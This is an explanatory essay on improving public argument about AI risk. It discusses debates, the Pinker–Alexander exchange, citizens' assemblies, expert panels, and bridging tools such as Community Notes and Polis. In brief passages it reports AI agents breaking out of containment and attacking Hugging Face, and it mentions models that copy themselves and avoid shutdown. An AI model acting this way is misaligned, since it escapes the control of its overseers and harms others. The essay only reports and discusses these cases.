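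In one study, government executives discussed contentious policies in pairs. They preferred to work with partners who seemed more receptive, but executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict whether their partners wanted to work with them. In another, Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a disagreement received fewer personal attacks later. Both results are correlations, and receptive people may be easier to get on with for other reasons. In a final experiment, researchers taught some writers to write more receptively, and readers then found them more attractive as partners and their messages more persuasive. This is better evidence of cause, but readers who call a message persuasive may not have been persuaded by it. In 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of one co-author, Francesca Gino, over misconduct in other studies, which she denies, so independent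 replications of this work would be especially useful.

Asking people to explain how a policy would work may not make their positions on it more moderate. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. The participants realised that they understood less than they had thought, and their positions became milder. Listing reasons for a position didn't have this effect. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments with 306, 405 and 343 participants in 2021, people again admitted to understanding less, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

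It is still worth asking a campaigner exactly how AI would kill everyone, or an accelerationist exactly what would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Listeners can then check the answers, even if neither speaker becomes more moderate.

Understanding an opponent doesn't reliably change minds either. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could mostly state each other's best arguments, but they still disagreed about as much as before. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) report more success in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, which covers three field experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, canvassers who offered only arguments about immigration had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, hostile attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted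 at least four months. A shift of that size would raise the share of voters friendlier than the original median voter from 50 to about 53 percent.

That method combined listening with storytelling. Broockman, Kalla and two colleagues later separated the two in *Listen for a Change?* (2025). They found that the stories persuaded people, and that people thought better of canvassers who listened well but were no more persuaded by them. This research concerns attitudes to groups of people, and a moving story about AI could easily make someone's forecast less accurate.

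No published controlled trial appears to have tested Rapoport's rules, double crux or the LessWrong guidelines as procedures. Researchers have used the ideological Turing test to measure understanding, but that doesn't show that taking the test improves an argument. They could run a cheap trial by randomly assigning pairs of opponents to an hour of either double crux or ordinary argument, then asking each person to write their opponent's case for the opponent's allies to judge.

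### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the resolution, and afterwards 64 percent did. In the Munk Debates, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

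A fall of three points is weak evidence of what the audience learned. Among 1,000 voters, it could result from 30 people changing their minds, or from 230 moving one way and 200 the other. The survey of Soares's audience at Harvard was more informative because it counted the people who moved in each direction. The debate's resolution was also so vague that two people who both put the risk at 5 percent could vote on opposite sides.

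Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described the confusion in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023). As with p(doom), it was unclear whether the risk under debate took into account future efforts to make AI safe, which LeCun expected to succeed. The speakers also drifted from whether the danger was real to how soon it might arrive, what governments should do, and whether other problems deserved more attention. The format rewarded speakers who could sway undecided listeners quickly, and nobody gained votes by pointing out that the two sides were answering different questions.

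### The Pinker and Alexander letters

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, with an audience vote and money at stake. Alexander angrily accused Pinker of making or repeating claims that people in Alexander's camp feared AI because they were men, were paranoid or lived unconventional lives.

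Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complex issue to two sides, select for zingers, and depend on who is in the audience. He thought any bet between the two of them should be on a prediction they could check. He had taken part in only one such event, also a Munk Debate, at which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he says observers agree that the debate wasn't edifying.

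His letter follows some of Rapoport's rules. He writes that he and Alexander agree on almost everything. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously. But he stands by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", and says that criticising an idea shouldn't be confused with attacking a person.

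Pinker hasn't always kept criticism of arguments separate from criticism of the people who make them. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who discuss existential threats from AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which had "jumped the shark". He objected to long chains of reasoning built on dubious assumptions, which is a fair criticism of an argument, but members of those movements could reasonably take his other remarks personally.

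Alexander replied that he also thought live debates were bad for finding the truth. He joked that he had proposed one because California law didn't allow him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable, and wanted to read it back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. But he decided to address Pinker's arguments before his own grievances, and he quoted the first argument before answering it.

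According to that argument, intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to machines. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that each generation of models has been better than the last at almost everything, and cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

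Alexander then turns to Pinker's record. He and Pinker took opposite sides in a written exchange about GPT-3 in 2022. Aaronson (2022), in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. One of the blunders was failing to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. Alexander says he had predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and that Pinker had guessed they wouldn't.

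Alexander's argument is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can usefully call one system more intelligent than another. It does less to show how powerful AI will become. He says there is no compelling reason to think progress will stop at any particular point, such as just below human level, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it will continue far above human level. Even if it does, a system may have to wait for slow experiments. How much it could achieve without them seems a better crux than the meaning of "intelligence".

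In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his reply in Quillette on 23 November, Pinker (2026) questions *AI 2027*. He quotes its bleaker ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and then remarks that 2027, the year the authors had thought most likely, is about six weeks away. In the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. The authors had meant that 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match or surpass people, so a reader could easily come away with the wrong date for the end of the world. A strict follower of Rapoport's first rule might have shown Alexander the summary before publishing it, and Alexander would probably have caught the problem.

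*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, awards points to both Alexander and Pinker. It finds that both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it, and that they disagree only about what kind of thing AI is. This summary is clearer than "doomer against optimist", but it leaves out a difference over policy. Alexander wants international agreements to slow AI down, while Pinker relies on careful engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control.

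The letters gave both men time to quote and check each other, and readers could follow the links. They also rewarded length and wit, so Pinker didn't avoid zingers by not debating on stage. Neither man had to answer follow-up questions on the spot, and they hadn't agreed on one question to debate or on when to stop. After Pinker's second piece, Alexander told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he was unsure of the etiquette.

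Pinker may have had more influence in private. The writer Richard Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker, and says that the exchange and an interview with the economist Robin Hanson shifted his views on AI "quite a bit". Hanania already knew both men and was still investigating the subject, so he was not trying to win a public argument against either. He admits that both are "anti-doomers", so the shift may partly reflect whom he asked.

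### Debates with more time and expertise

Liron Shapira has tried several formats for his podcast, Doom Debates. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) debated nine people at a rationalist conference in Berkeley. He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would have a lethal outcome. When half the audience raised their flags, a new challenger replaced the current one.

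Dividing the case into three claims improved on the Munk resolution, because listeners could see which step each challenger rejected. The first challenger argued that superintelligence might need more electricity than the Earth can supply, and that human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, like a ball that is almost perfectly smooth. Shapira answered the electricity point by noting that a human brain runs on 20 watts. The ball comparison is more interesting, but the flags let the audience remove a speaker at any moment, which gave the challenger little reason to develop it slowly.

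A longer conversation with one specialist left more room for detail. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, shares many of Shapira's fears but thinks technical research on alignment is going better than expected. Shapira published their 66-minute conversation as *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Its chapters separate misuse of AI, misalignment, and whether society will correct its mistakes. About 17 minutes cover whether alignment will work, the men's main disagreement. Separating these questions makes the 25% in the title easier to interpret, because someone can be fairly hopeful about alignment and still fear what people will do with AI. But the title advertises the resignation and the number, which were probably the best way to attract viewers.

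Shapira also attempted an ideological Turing test on air in April 2026, when he debated the investor Steven Balik after the attack on Sam Altman's home about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for violence. *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* labels nearly 15 minutes of the recording as Shapira passing the test and just over one minute as finding common ground. Shapira applied the label himself, whereas Caplan's version of the test needs judges from the other side who don't know which writer is the impostor. The attempt was still useful because Balik could correct him. However, the episode opens with a heated clip from later in the conversation, in which Balik calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" and Shapira complains that they are escalating.

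### Who benefits from good manners?

Rules of civility may favour people who are already comfortable. A company's spokesman is paid to stay calm, while an illustrator who thinks the company stole her work isn't. If a moderator asks her to begin by saying what she has learned from him, she has to spend some of her time complimenting the company. Martin Luther King's 1963 *Letter from Birmingham Jail* made a broader complaint about moderates who cared more about order than justice. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, and that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. A critic who carefully restates the industry's question may already have accepted the framing she most wanted to dispute.

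These are good reasons not to confuse accuracy with politeness. Sabien's guidelines don't require anyone to sound pleasant. The illustrator can be furious and still quote the company correctly, and she can reject its question as long as she states it. The spokesman should have to restate her complaint too, which would stop him from answering a question about consent with figures about customer satisfaction. A moderator who interrupts swearing but lets a misquotation pass helps the person with better media training.

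Charity can also lead people to misstate a view, as Bensinger argued in a 2022 LessWrong post whose title calls charity "bad" and steelmanning "niche". A polite listener might decide that Yudkowsky can't want everyone to stop building superintelligence, and must mean that companies should spend more on safety. She may find that position stronger, but it isn't his. Bensinger prefers the ideological Turing test, which requires people to state what their opponents believe, not what those opponents ought to believe.

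It is hard to describe a movement's views accurately, however. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run a company that wants to automate work, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that critics say their company will destroy the world but offer "no standard argument to respond to". Whichever version of the argument they answer, somebody can say it isn't the real one. A sensible solution is to answer a named person or text and claim to have refuted only that, as Alexander did with Pinker.

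Some claims deserve blunt rejection. If an executive says that no AI agent has ever broken out of its test environment, a journalist shouldn't look for a charitable interpretation. Dennett admits that he struggles to follow Rapoport's rules and thinks that some targets don't deserve the effort. No one has time to restate every bad argument at its best, and doing so might make a fringe view look respectable.

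A blunt critic can still quote the claim and say what is wrong with it. "That's false, and OpenAI's own report says so" takes no longer than calling the executive a liar, and it gives the audience something to check. The harder case is a critic who repeatedly dismisses a view to a large audience and then declines to defend the dismissal. In Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the two hosts devote a segment to whether Pinker owes them a debate. He probably doesn't owe anyone a staged debate, given what such debates reward. But someone who publicly calls a view preposterous should be willing to answer its best defender in public, as Pinker did at considerable length.

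## What can citizens' assemblies and expert panels contribute?

Pinker and Alexander wrote for readers who mostly favoured one of them already. A *citizens' assembly* instead puts the argument to a group that organisers choose by lot to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A *deliberative poll*, the method of the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, follows most of the same steps but ends with a survey instead of joint recommendations.

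### What each step removes

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery. Belgium convened a panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian presidency reports that the organisers posted 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 acceptances. They then drew 60 people who roughly matched the country by region, sex and education, with extra places for the young. Because nobody can campaign for a place, members have no supporters who might punish them for changing their minds. But 93 percent of the people invited didn't accept, and those who give up three weekends are probably more interested in politics than most.

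Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing that argues both sides, so a speaker gains little by pretending there is no opposing case. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll that Meta ran with Stanford in October 2023 on how chatbots should treat their users. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave the case for and against each proposal.

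Small groups then discuss the proposals with a facilitator. At Meta's forum, the facilitator was software that managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had stayed silent and intervened when someone was uncivil. An outraged remark in such a group earns no likes or followers, and the angriest person can't take up all the speaking time.

Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. This makes the experts address what puzzles the public instead of what they had planned to say, and makes it harder for any participant to use a question to show off.

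The two methods differ most in their last step. In a deliberative poll, each person answers the same survey before and after deliberating, so people can change their minds without announcing it. Members of an assembly usually have to agree on a text. The Belgians voted on theirs in plenary after hearing one another's reasons, and approved every message almost unanimously. They may really have agreed, or some may have been reluctant to object alone after three friendly weekends together.

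Deliberation can change opinions a lot. Colorado Politics (2026) reports an unusually large shift in an American deliberative poll, where Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent. In a 2010 study, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had residents of the New Haven area discuss two local issues in different orders to measure the effect of the discussion itself. Discussion changed views on sharing tax revenue, which few people had thought about, much more than views on expanding the airport, which people had argued about for years. Most voters know little about AI policy, so deliberation would probably change their views more than a veteran campaigner's.

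### What happened when the subject was AI

Meta's forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another 1,108 people answered the two surveys without taking part in the discussions. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Opposition among the American participants rose from 36 to 52 percent, and their average rating of the proposal fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings also fell by about 0.37 points among Americans who only answered the surveys, so the forum itself probably accounts for about three-fifths of the drop in participants' ratings.

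On most proposals the forum made no clear difference. Chang and colleagues compare the two groups on 36 proposals, and participants' ratings changed significantly more or less than the comparison group's on only four of them in the United States and 11 in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two such differences per country. The comparison is also imperfect. Only 39 percent of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74 percent of the comparison group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been keener on the subject from the start. Chang and colleagues reasonably add that an opinion is worth knowing if people still hold it after hearing the counter-arguments.

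Stanford ran a similar event in November 2025 for Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, with 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, though less so if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises the same findings but doesn't name any product that Meta changed as a result.

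The Belgian panel had a much broader task: to set out its view of how AI should develop in Europe, the risks and opportunities, and what politicians and companies should concentrate on for the next five years. Its nine messages included demands that AI help workers without replacing them, that humans remain responsible for decisions in war, and that the EU lead efforts towards global agreements. The members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the change the panel caused.

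FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, said that the panel's vision would "inspire" the European Commission and the Belgian government. At the last session, a ministry official guaranteed that the work would reach politicians, but this did not commit them to act on it or respond.

In other cases, nobody in power had asked for advice. In October 2025, Stanford gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Seven months later, the state's legislators passed a bill to repeal large parts of that law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislators hadn't commissioned the discussion and had no obligation to respond to its participants.

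### An assembly on catastrophe

None of these groups had catastrophic risk as its subject, though the Belgians came closest when they discussed weapons. Nor did two smaller groups. A jury of 24 people in Ireland considered AI in health care (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025), and 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI in general (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). None of the project titles listed in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* refers to catastrophe. No assembly or deliberative poll anywhere appears to have made extinction or loss of control its main question.

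AI risk would be a harder subject for a citizens' assembly than chatbots, because the briefing would be mostly disputed forecasts. Sixty people chosen by lot can't work out in three weekends whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, when specialists failed to agree in eight weeks. But they could decide which precautions are worth taking at each figure, a question that depends on values as well as expertise. A suitable question might be, "What should a company have to prove before it lets AI systems carry out AI research unsupervised?" The joint text by the *AI 2027* team and the defenders of AI as a normal technology could serve as a first draft of the briefing, since both sides have already approved it.

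A small assembly can also miss people with uncommon views. If 2 percent of the population hold some view, there is about a 30 percent chance that none of 60 randomly chosen people will hold it (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). Witnesses would have to make up for this by presenting the less popular positions.

### How expert panels state disagreement

Citizens' assemblies depend on experts to explain what researchers know, and so do governments. On climate change, governments have relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 1988. Two newer bodies do similar work on AI.

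| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | An elected bureau, mostly from government nominations | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who controls the text? | Scientists write it; governments approve the summary line by line | The writers | The panel's members |
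| How do they grade evidence? | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | Ordinary language, with lists of gaps in the evidence | The founding resolution sets no scale |
| How do they record dissent? | Authors must describe differing scientific views | Mostly by describing the range of opinion | The founding resolution sets no format |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rates the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Together these ratings give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the panel can also estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1.

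This would be useful for AI because people often confuse weak evidence with a small risk. A panel might have *low confidence* in every estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. A company's spokesman could easily present that as a finding that the risk is low, when the panel had only said that nobody knows. Fixed terms can still be misunderstood. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers take "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps.

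Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The first full edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and some thought it was only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. This summary is fair to all of them, but a minister can't tell from it whether "some" means three people or half the field, or what evidence would change anyone's mind. The report could give the number of contributors who hold each view and the main question that divides them.

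The 2026 edition judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows how quickly a yearly assessment can go out of date, although it doesn't refute the judgement, because OpenAI then contained the agents. Bengio's team had already begun publishing shorter updates between editions.

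The UN panel is newer. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from the same country or institution. These rules make the panel more representative than a group chosen by one chair, but an American official who opposed it from the start may disregard its findings even if the science is good.

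### What consensus leaves out

Experts who write together tend to settle on what they can all accept. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise in sea level of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that the ice sheets would flow faster into the sea, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to estimate its effect. The report disclosed this, but a reader who looked only at the range would have missed the most alarming possibility. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range and added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

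Averages can hide a warning in the same way. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 20 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, but the mean is about 2.1 percent. A legislator who would support a safety law only if the risk were above 1 percent would vote against it after hearing the median and for it after hearing the mean. She can't learn from either figure whether the tenth expert has seen something the others haven't, which is what she most needs to know. A good panel would publish all ten estimates and give the dissenter a page to explain hers.

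The Belgian organisers did something similar when they recorded that one member thought making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage would mainly punish research, and that another abstained because he had hardly been able to take part in a debate. Readers can therefore see that not everyone had been heard, even though the message had nearly unanimous support.

### Who frames the question?

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) makes the most detailed case against such panels. Petit and Oleart watched all three weekends in Belgium and a 2023 European panel on virtual worlds, and concluded that the organisers had used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. They call this "citizenwashing", their version of the charge of "ethics washing".

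Petit and Oleart object first to the question. The Belgian participants had to discuss *how* AI should develop, which assumed that it should. They also got no introductory briefing, because the organisers wanted them to start from their own thoughts and feelings. In practice, their first impressions came from 15 demonstrations of AI products and a reading list that included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. When participants turned out to be critical of AI, the organisers changed their choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

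This last detail is the most damaging because the rise in trust could mean that people lost unfounded fears as they learned more, or that they heard from too many enthusiasts, and the survey can't distinguish the two. Participants in all four countries also thought better of AI after an event that Meta, which sells AI, had helped to run.

Petit and Oleart may overstate how obedient the citizens were. Press Club Brussels reports that the panel's worries about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what the EU's AI Act covers. The panel also called monopolies in AI a possible danger to democracy, which a technology company is unlikely to have wanted. The two researchers could follow only the French-speaking groups, and their account depends on how they interpreted what they saw. Even if their conclusion is wrong, organisers shouldn't choose the witnesses alone. For an assembly on AI risk,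 a supporter of a pause, an accelerationist and a critic of present harms could each nominate a third of the experts and approve the question. The organisers would have to publish any later change and the reason for it.

Interests are harder to balance on an expert panel, because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that make them. AI companies, among others, commented on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. Some interests aren't financial. Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter, so an accelerationist might expect him to favour alarming evidence. UN panel members have to disclose conflicts of interest, which is a sensible minimum. Excluding everyone with a stake or a public opinion would leave few people worth asking, so it matters more that critics can see who wrote each chapter and what reviewers objected to.

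### Who has to listen?

Governments can ignore an assembly with little consequence if few people have heard of it. Ireland avoided this by linking assemblies to referendums. Its earlier groups considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then approved constitutional changes on these issues in 2015 and 2018. An Irish parliamentary committee has twice called for an assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

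That doesn't mean governments should have to follow an assembly's recommendations. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Sixty people chosen by lot can't lose an election if they get it wrong, and everyone else has to trust a discussion they didn't hear. A government could instead promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly within, say, six months, and explain any it rejects. Voters could then judge both the recommendations and the government's answers.

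The wider public also has to find out what was said. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests using media coverage to spread the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions. The Belgian members, however, were surprised at how little interest their country's media took in them. Without coverage, an assembly may improve the views of 60 people without changing the public argument.

The Living Library summarises a study by Connected by Data that suggests having citizens review AI summits and scientific reports, which would bring the two kinds of panel together. Experts would say how likely a harm is and how sure they are, and citizens would say how much of that risk they would accept and in return for what.

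### Managing a disagreement that lasts

All this could work well and still leave people divided, especially where a dispute is partly about values. A group that insists on consensus will then tend to silence its minority or choose wording vague enough for everyone to sign. An alternative is to accept the disagreement and build institutions that let people make decisions, record objections and reconsider on a fixed date.

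In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Three of its 16 members opposed all such research, and the report included their dissent. In 1990 Parliament turned the limit into law and set up a regulator to license and inspect the work. People who thought an embryo had a right to life didn't change their minds, but they had a clear rule, a body that enforced it and a Parliament they could ask to change it.

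In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed applying to AI the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about extinction and someone worried about biased hiring software could both vote for independent audits without agreeing which danger is worse.

People who disagree about AI risk can also support the same law if its effects depend on future evidence. Suppose a parliament requires outside evaluators to test the most capable models for the next two years. If the evaluators find a model that can copy itself and avoid being switched off, the regulator may halt the training of larger models for 90 days. If they find no such model, the law expires unless parliament renews it. An accelerationist can vote for this law because he expects it to expire, and a safety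 campaigner can vote for it because she expects the evaluators to find such a model.

This approach suits some people in the AI dispute better than others. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone can't be content with a review in two years, because it may come too late. An accelerationist can object that the review won't help patients who die waiting for a delayed medicine. Britain also took six years to turn Warnock's recommendations into law, and few people on either side expect AI to advance slowly enough to allow for that.

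One response is to prefer steps that a later government can undo, but the camps disagree about which steps those are. Supporters of a pause think companies can always resume training. David Sacks would say the United States might never recover a lead it lost to China. If parliament chooses the pause anyway, it can at least publish his objection alongside the law, with the date when he can ask for another vote.

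## Can platforms and AI mediators improve the argument?

Most people will never sit in an assembly and instead follow the argument about AI on social media, where ranking software favours posts that people are likely to click on, share or answer. Angry posts do well under that rule. *Bridging* instead ranks or selects content by how much people who usually disagree with one another approve of it.

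### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter, now X, began testing the best-known example in January 2021. In Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. An early version accepted a note if 84 percent of its ratings were favourable, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating like this:

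predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the software infers from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't account for, and X shows a note to everyone only if this term is high enough.

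Suppose a post claims that every AI researcher expects extinction. Note A reads, "Doomer propaganda. Nobody serious believes this." Note B cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers and points out that giving extinction a 10 percent chance isn't the same as expecting it. Three of the four raters are accelerationists and the fourth is a safety campaigner. The overall mean is 0.5 and all the rater terms are 0.

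| | Viewpoint | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerationist 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerationist 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety campaigner | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of helpful ratings | | 75% | 75% |
| Note viewpoint that fits best | | −0.5 | +0.17 |
| Note term that fits best | | 0 | +0.33 |

Both notes have the same share of helpful ratings, but a viewpoint of −0.5 explains every rating of note A. The model predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for each accelerationist and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the campaigner, which leaves nothing for the note term to explain. Viewpoint can't explain note B's ratings, because people on both sides rated it helpful. In this simple case, the note term equals the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus the overall mean. Note B's is (0.67 + 1) / 2 − 0.5, or 0.33. The three accelerationists have the same total weight as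 the one campaigner, so recruiting more of them wouldn't help note A.

The real software estimates all the terms at once from a huge number of ratings. It also pulls the note term towards zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that a rater's measured viewpoint closely matches their position between left and right. This is the biggest weakness of bridging for arguments about AI, because opinion on AI doesn't divide neatly along that line. A note that supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon found helpful could count as bridging even if every accelerationist objected to it.

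### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Notes that pass the test are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites one estimate that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another that the spread of misleading posts fell by 62 percent on average.

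Many notes arrive too late to do this much good. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites earlier findings that notes often miss a post's first and most viral phase, and that only a small fraction ever become visible. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a visible note can also disappear if later ratings are worse.

X has responded by letting AI systems write notes since September 2025, while people still rate them. Li and Bakker's system published 1,614 notes over three months. X showed 13 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of human notes on the same posts. But X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so most of the human notes came earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes.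 The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller among people with stronger views, especially on the right.

The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, which also runs X. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it was first in 60 percent of cases. X displayed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. On 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied, but some may never have seen the post or may have stopped bothering to write notes.

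All six of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so the company is reporting on its own product. Outsiders can check much of it, because X publishes the ratings and the scoring software. A comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, used this data to show that notes were slow. Human ratings also limit the company, since it can't publish a note that one side rejects. But it trained its writer on what raters had found helpful, which isn't always true. It also supplies half the displayed notes, which gives it a lot of influence over which corrections people see, including on posts about whether its own models are dangerous.

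Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once the Community Notes model has accounted for ideology, it gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. They propose giving more weight to reliable raters, partly to make the system harder to manipulate.

Even a perfect notes system would cover only part of the argument about AI. A note can correct someone who says that no AI agent has ever escaped a test environment, but it can't settle whether one will escape for good by 2035. If the two camps rate every note on that question differently, no note will appear.

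### Polis

Polis, an online tool for large consultations, is designed to find agreement on opinions rather than on corrections. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to a statement, so they can't humiliate whoever wrote it in the usual way. The software maps participants so that those who vote alike are close together, divides them into groups, and highlights statements that every group tends to accept.

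One way to score a statement is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree with it. Imagine 80 accelerationists and 20 safety campaigners. If 76 of the accelerationists and 4 of the campaigners agree that "regulators should leave AI alone", the statement has 80 percent support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If 56 accelerationists and 14 campaigners agree that "companies should report serious incidents within a week", that statement has 70 percent support but scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Polis would highlight the second statement. Polis forms its groups from the votes in each consultation, so they can follow the real division over AI, which the viewpoints in Community Notes may miss.

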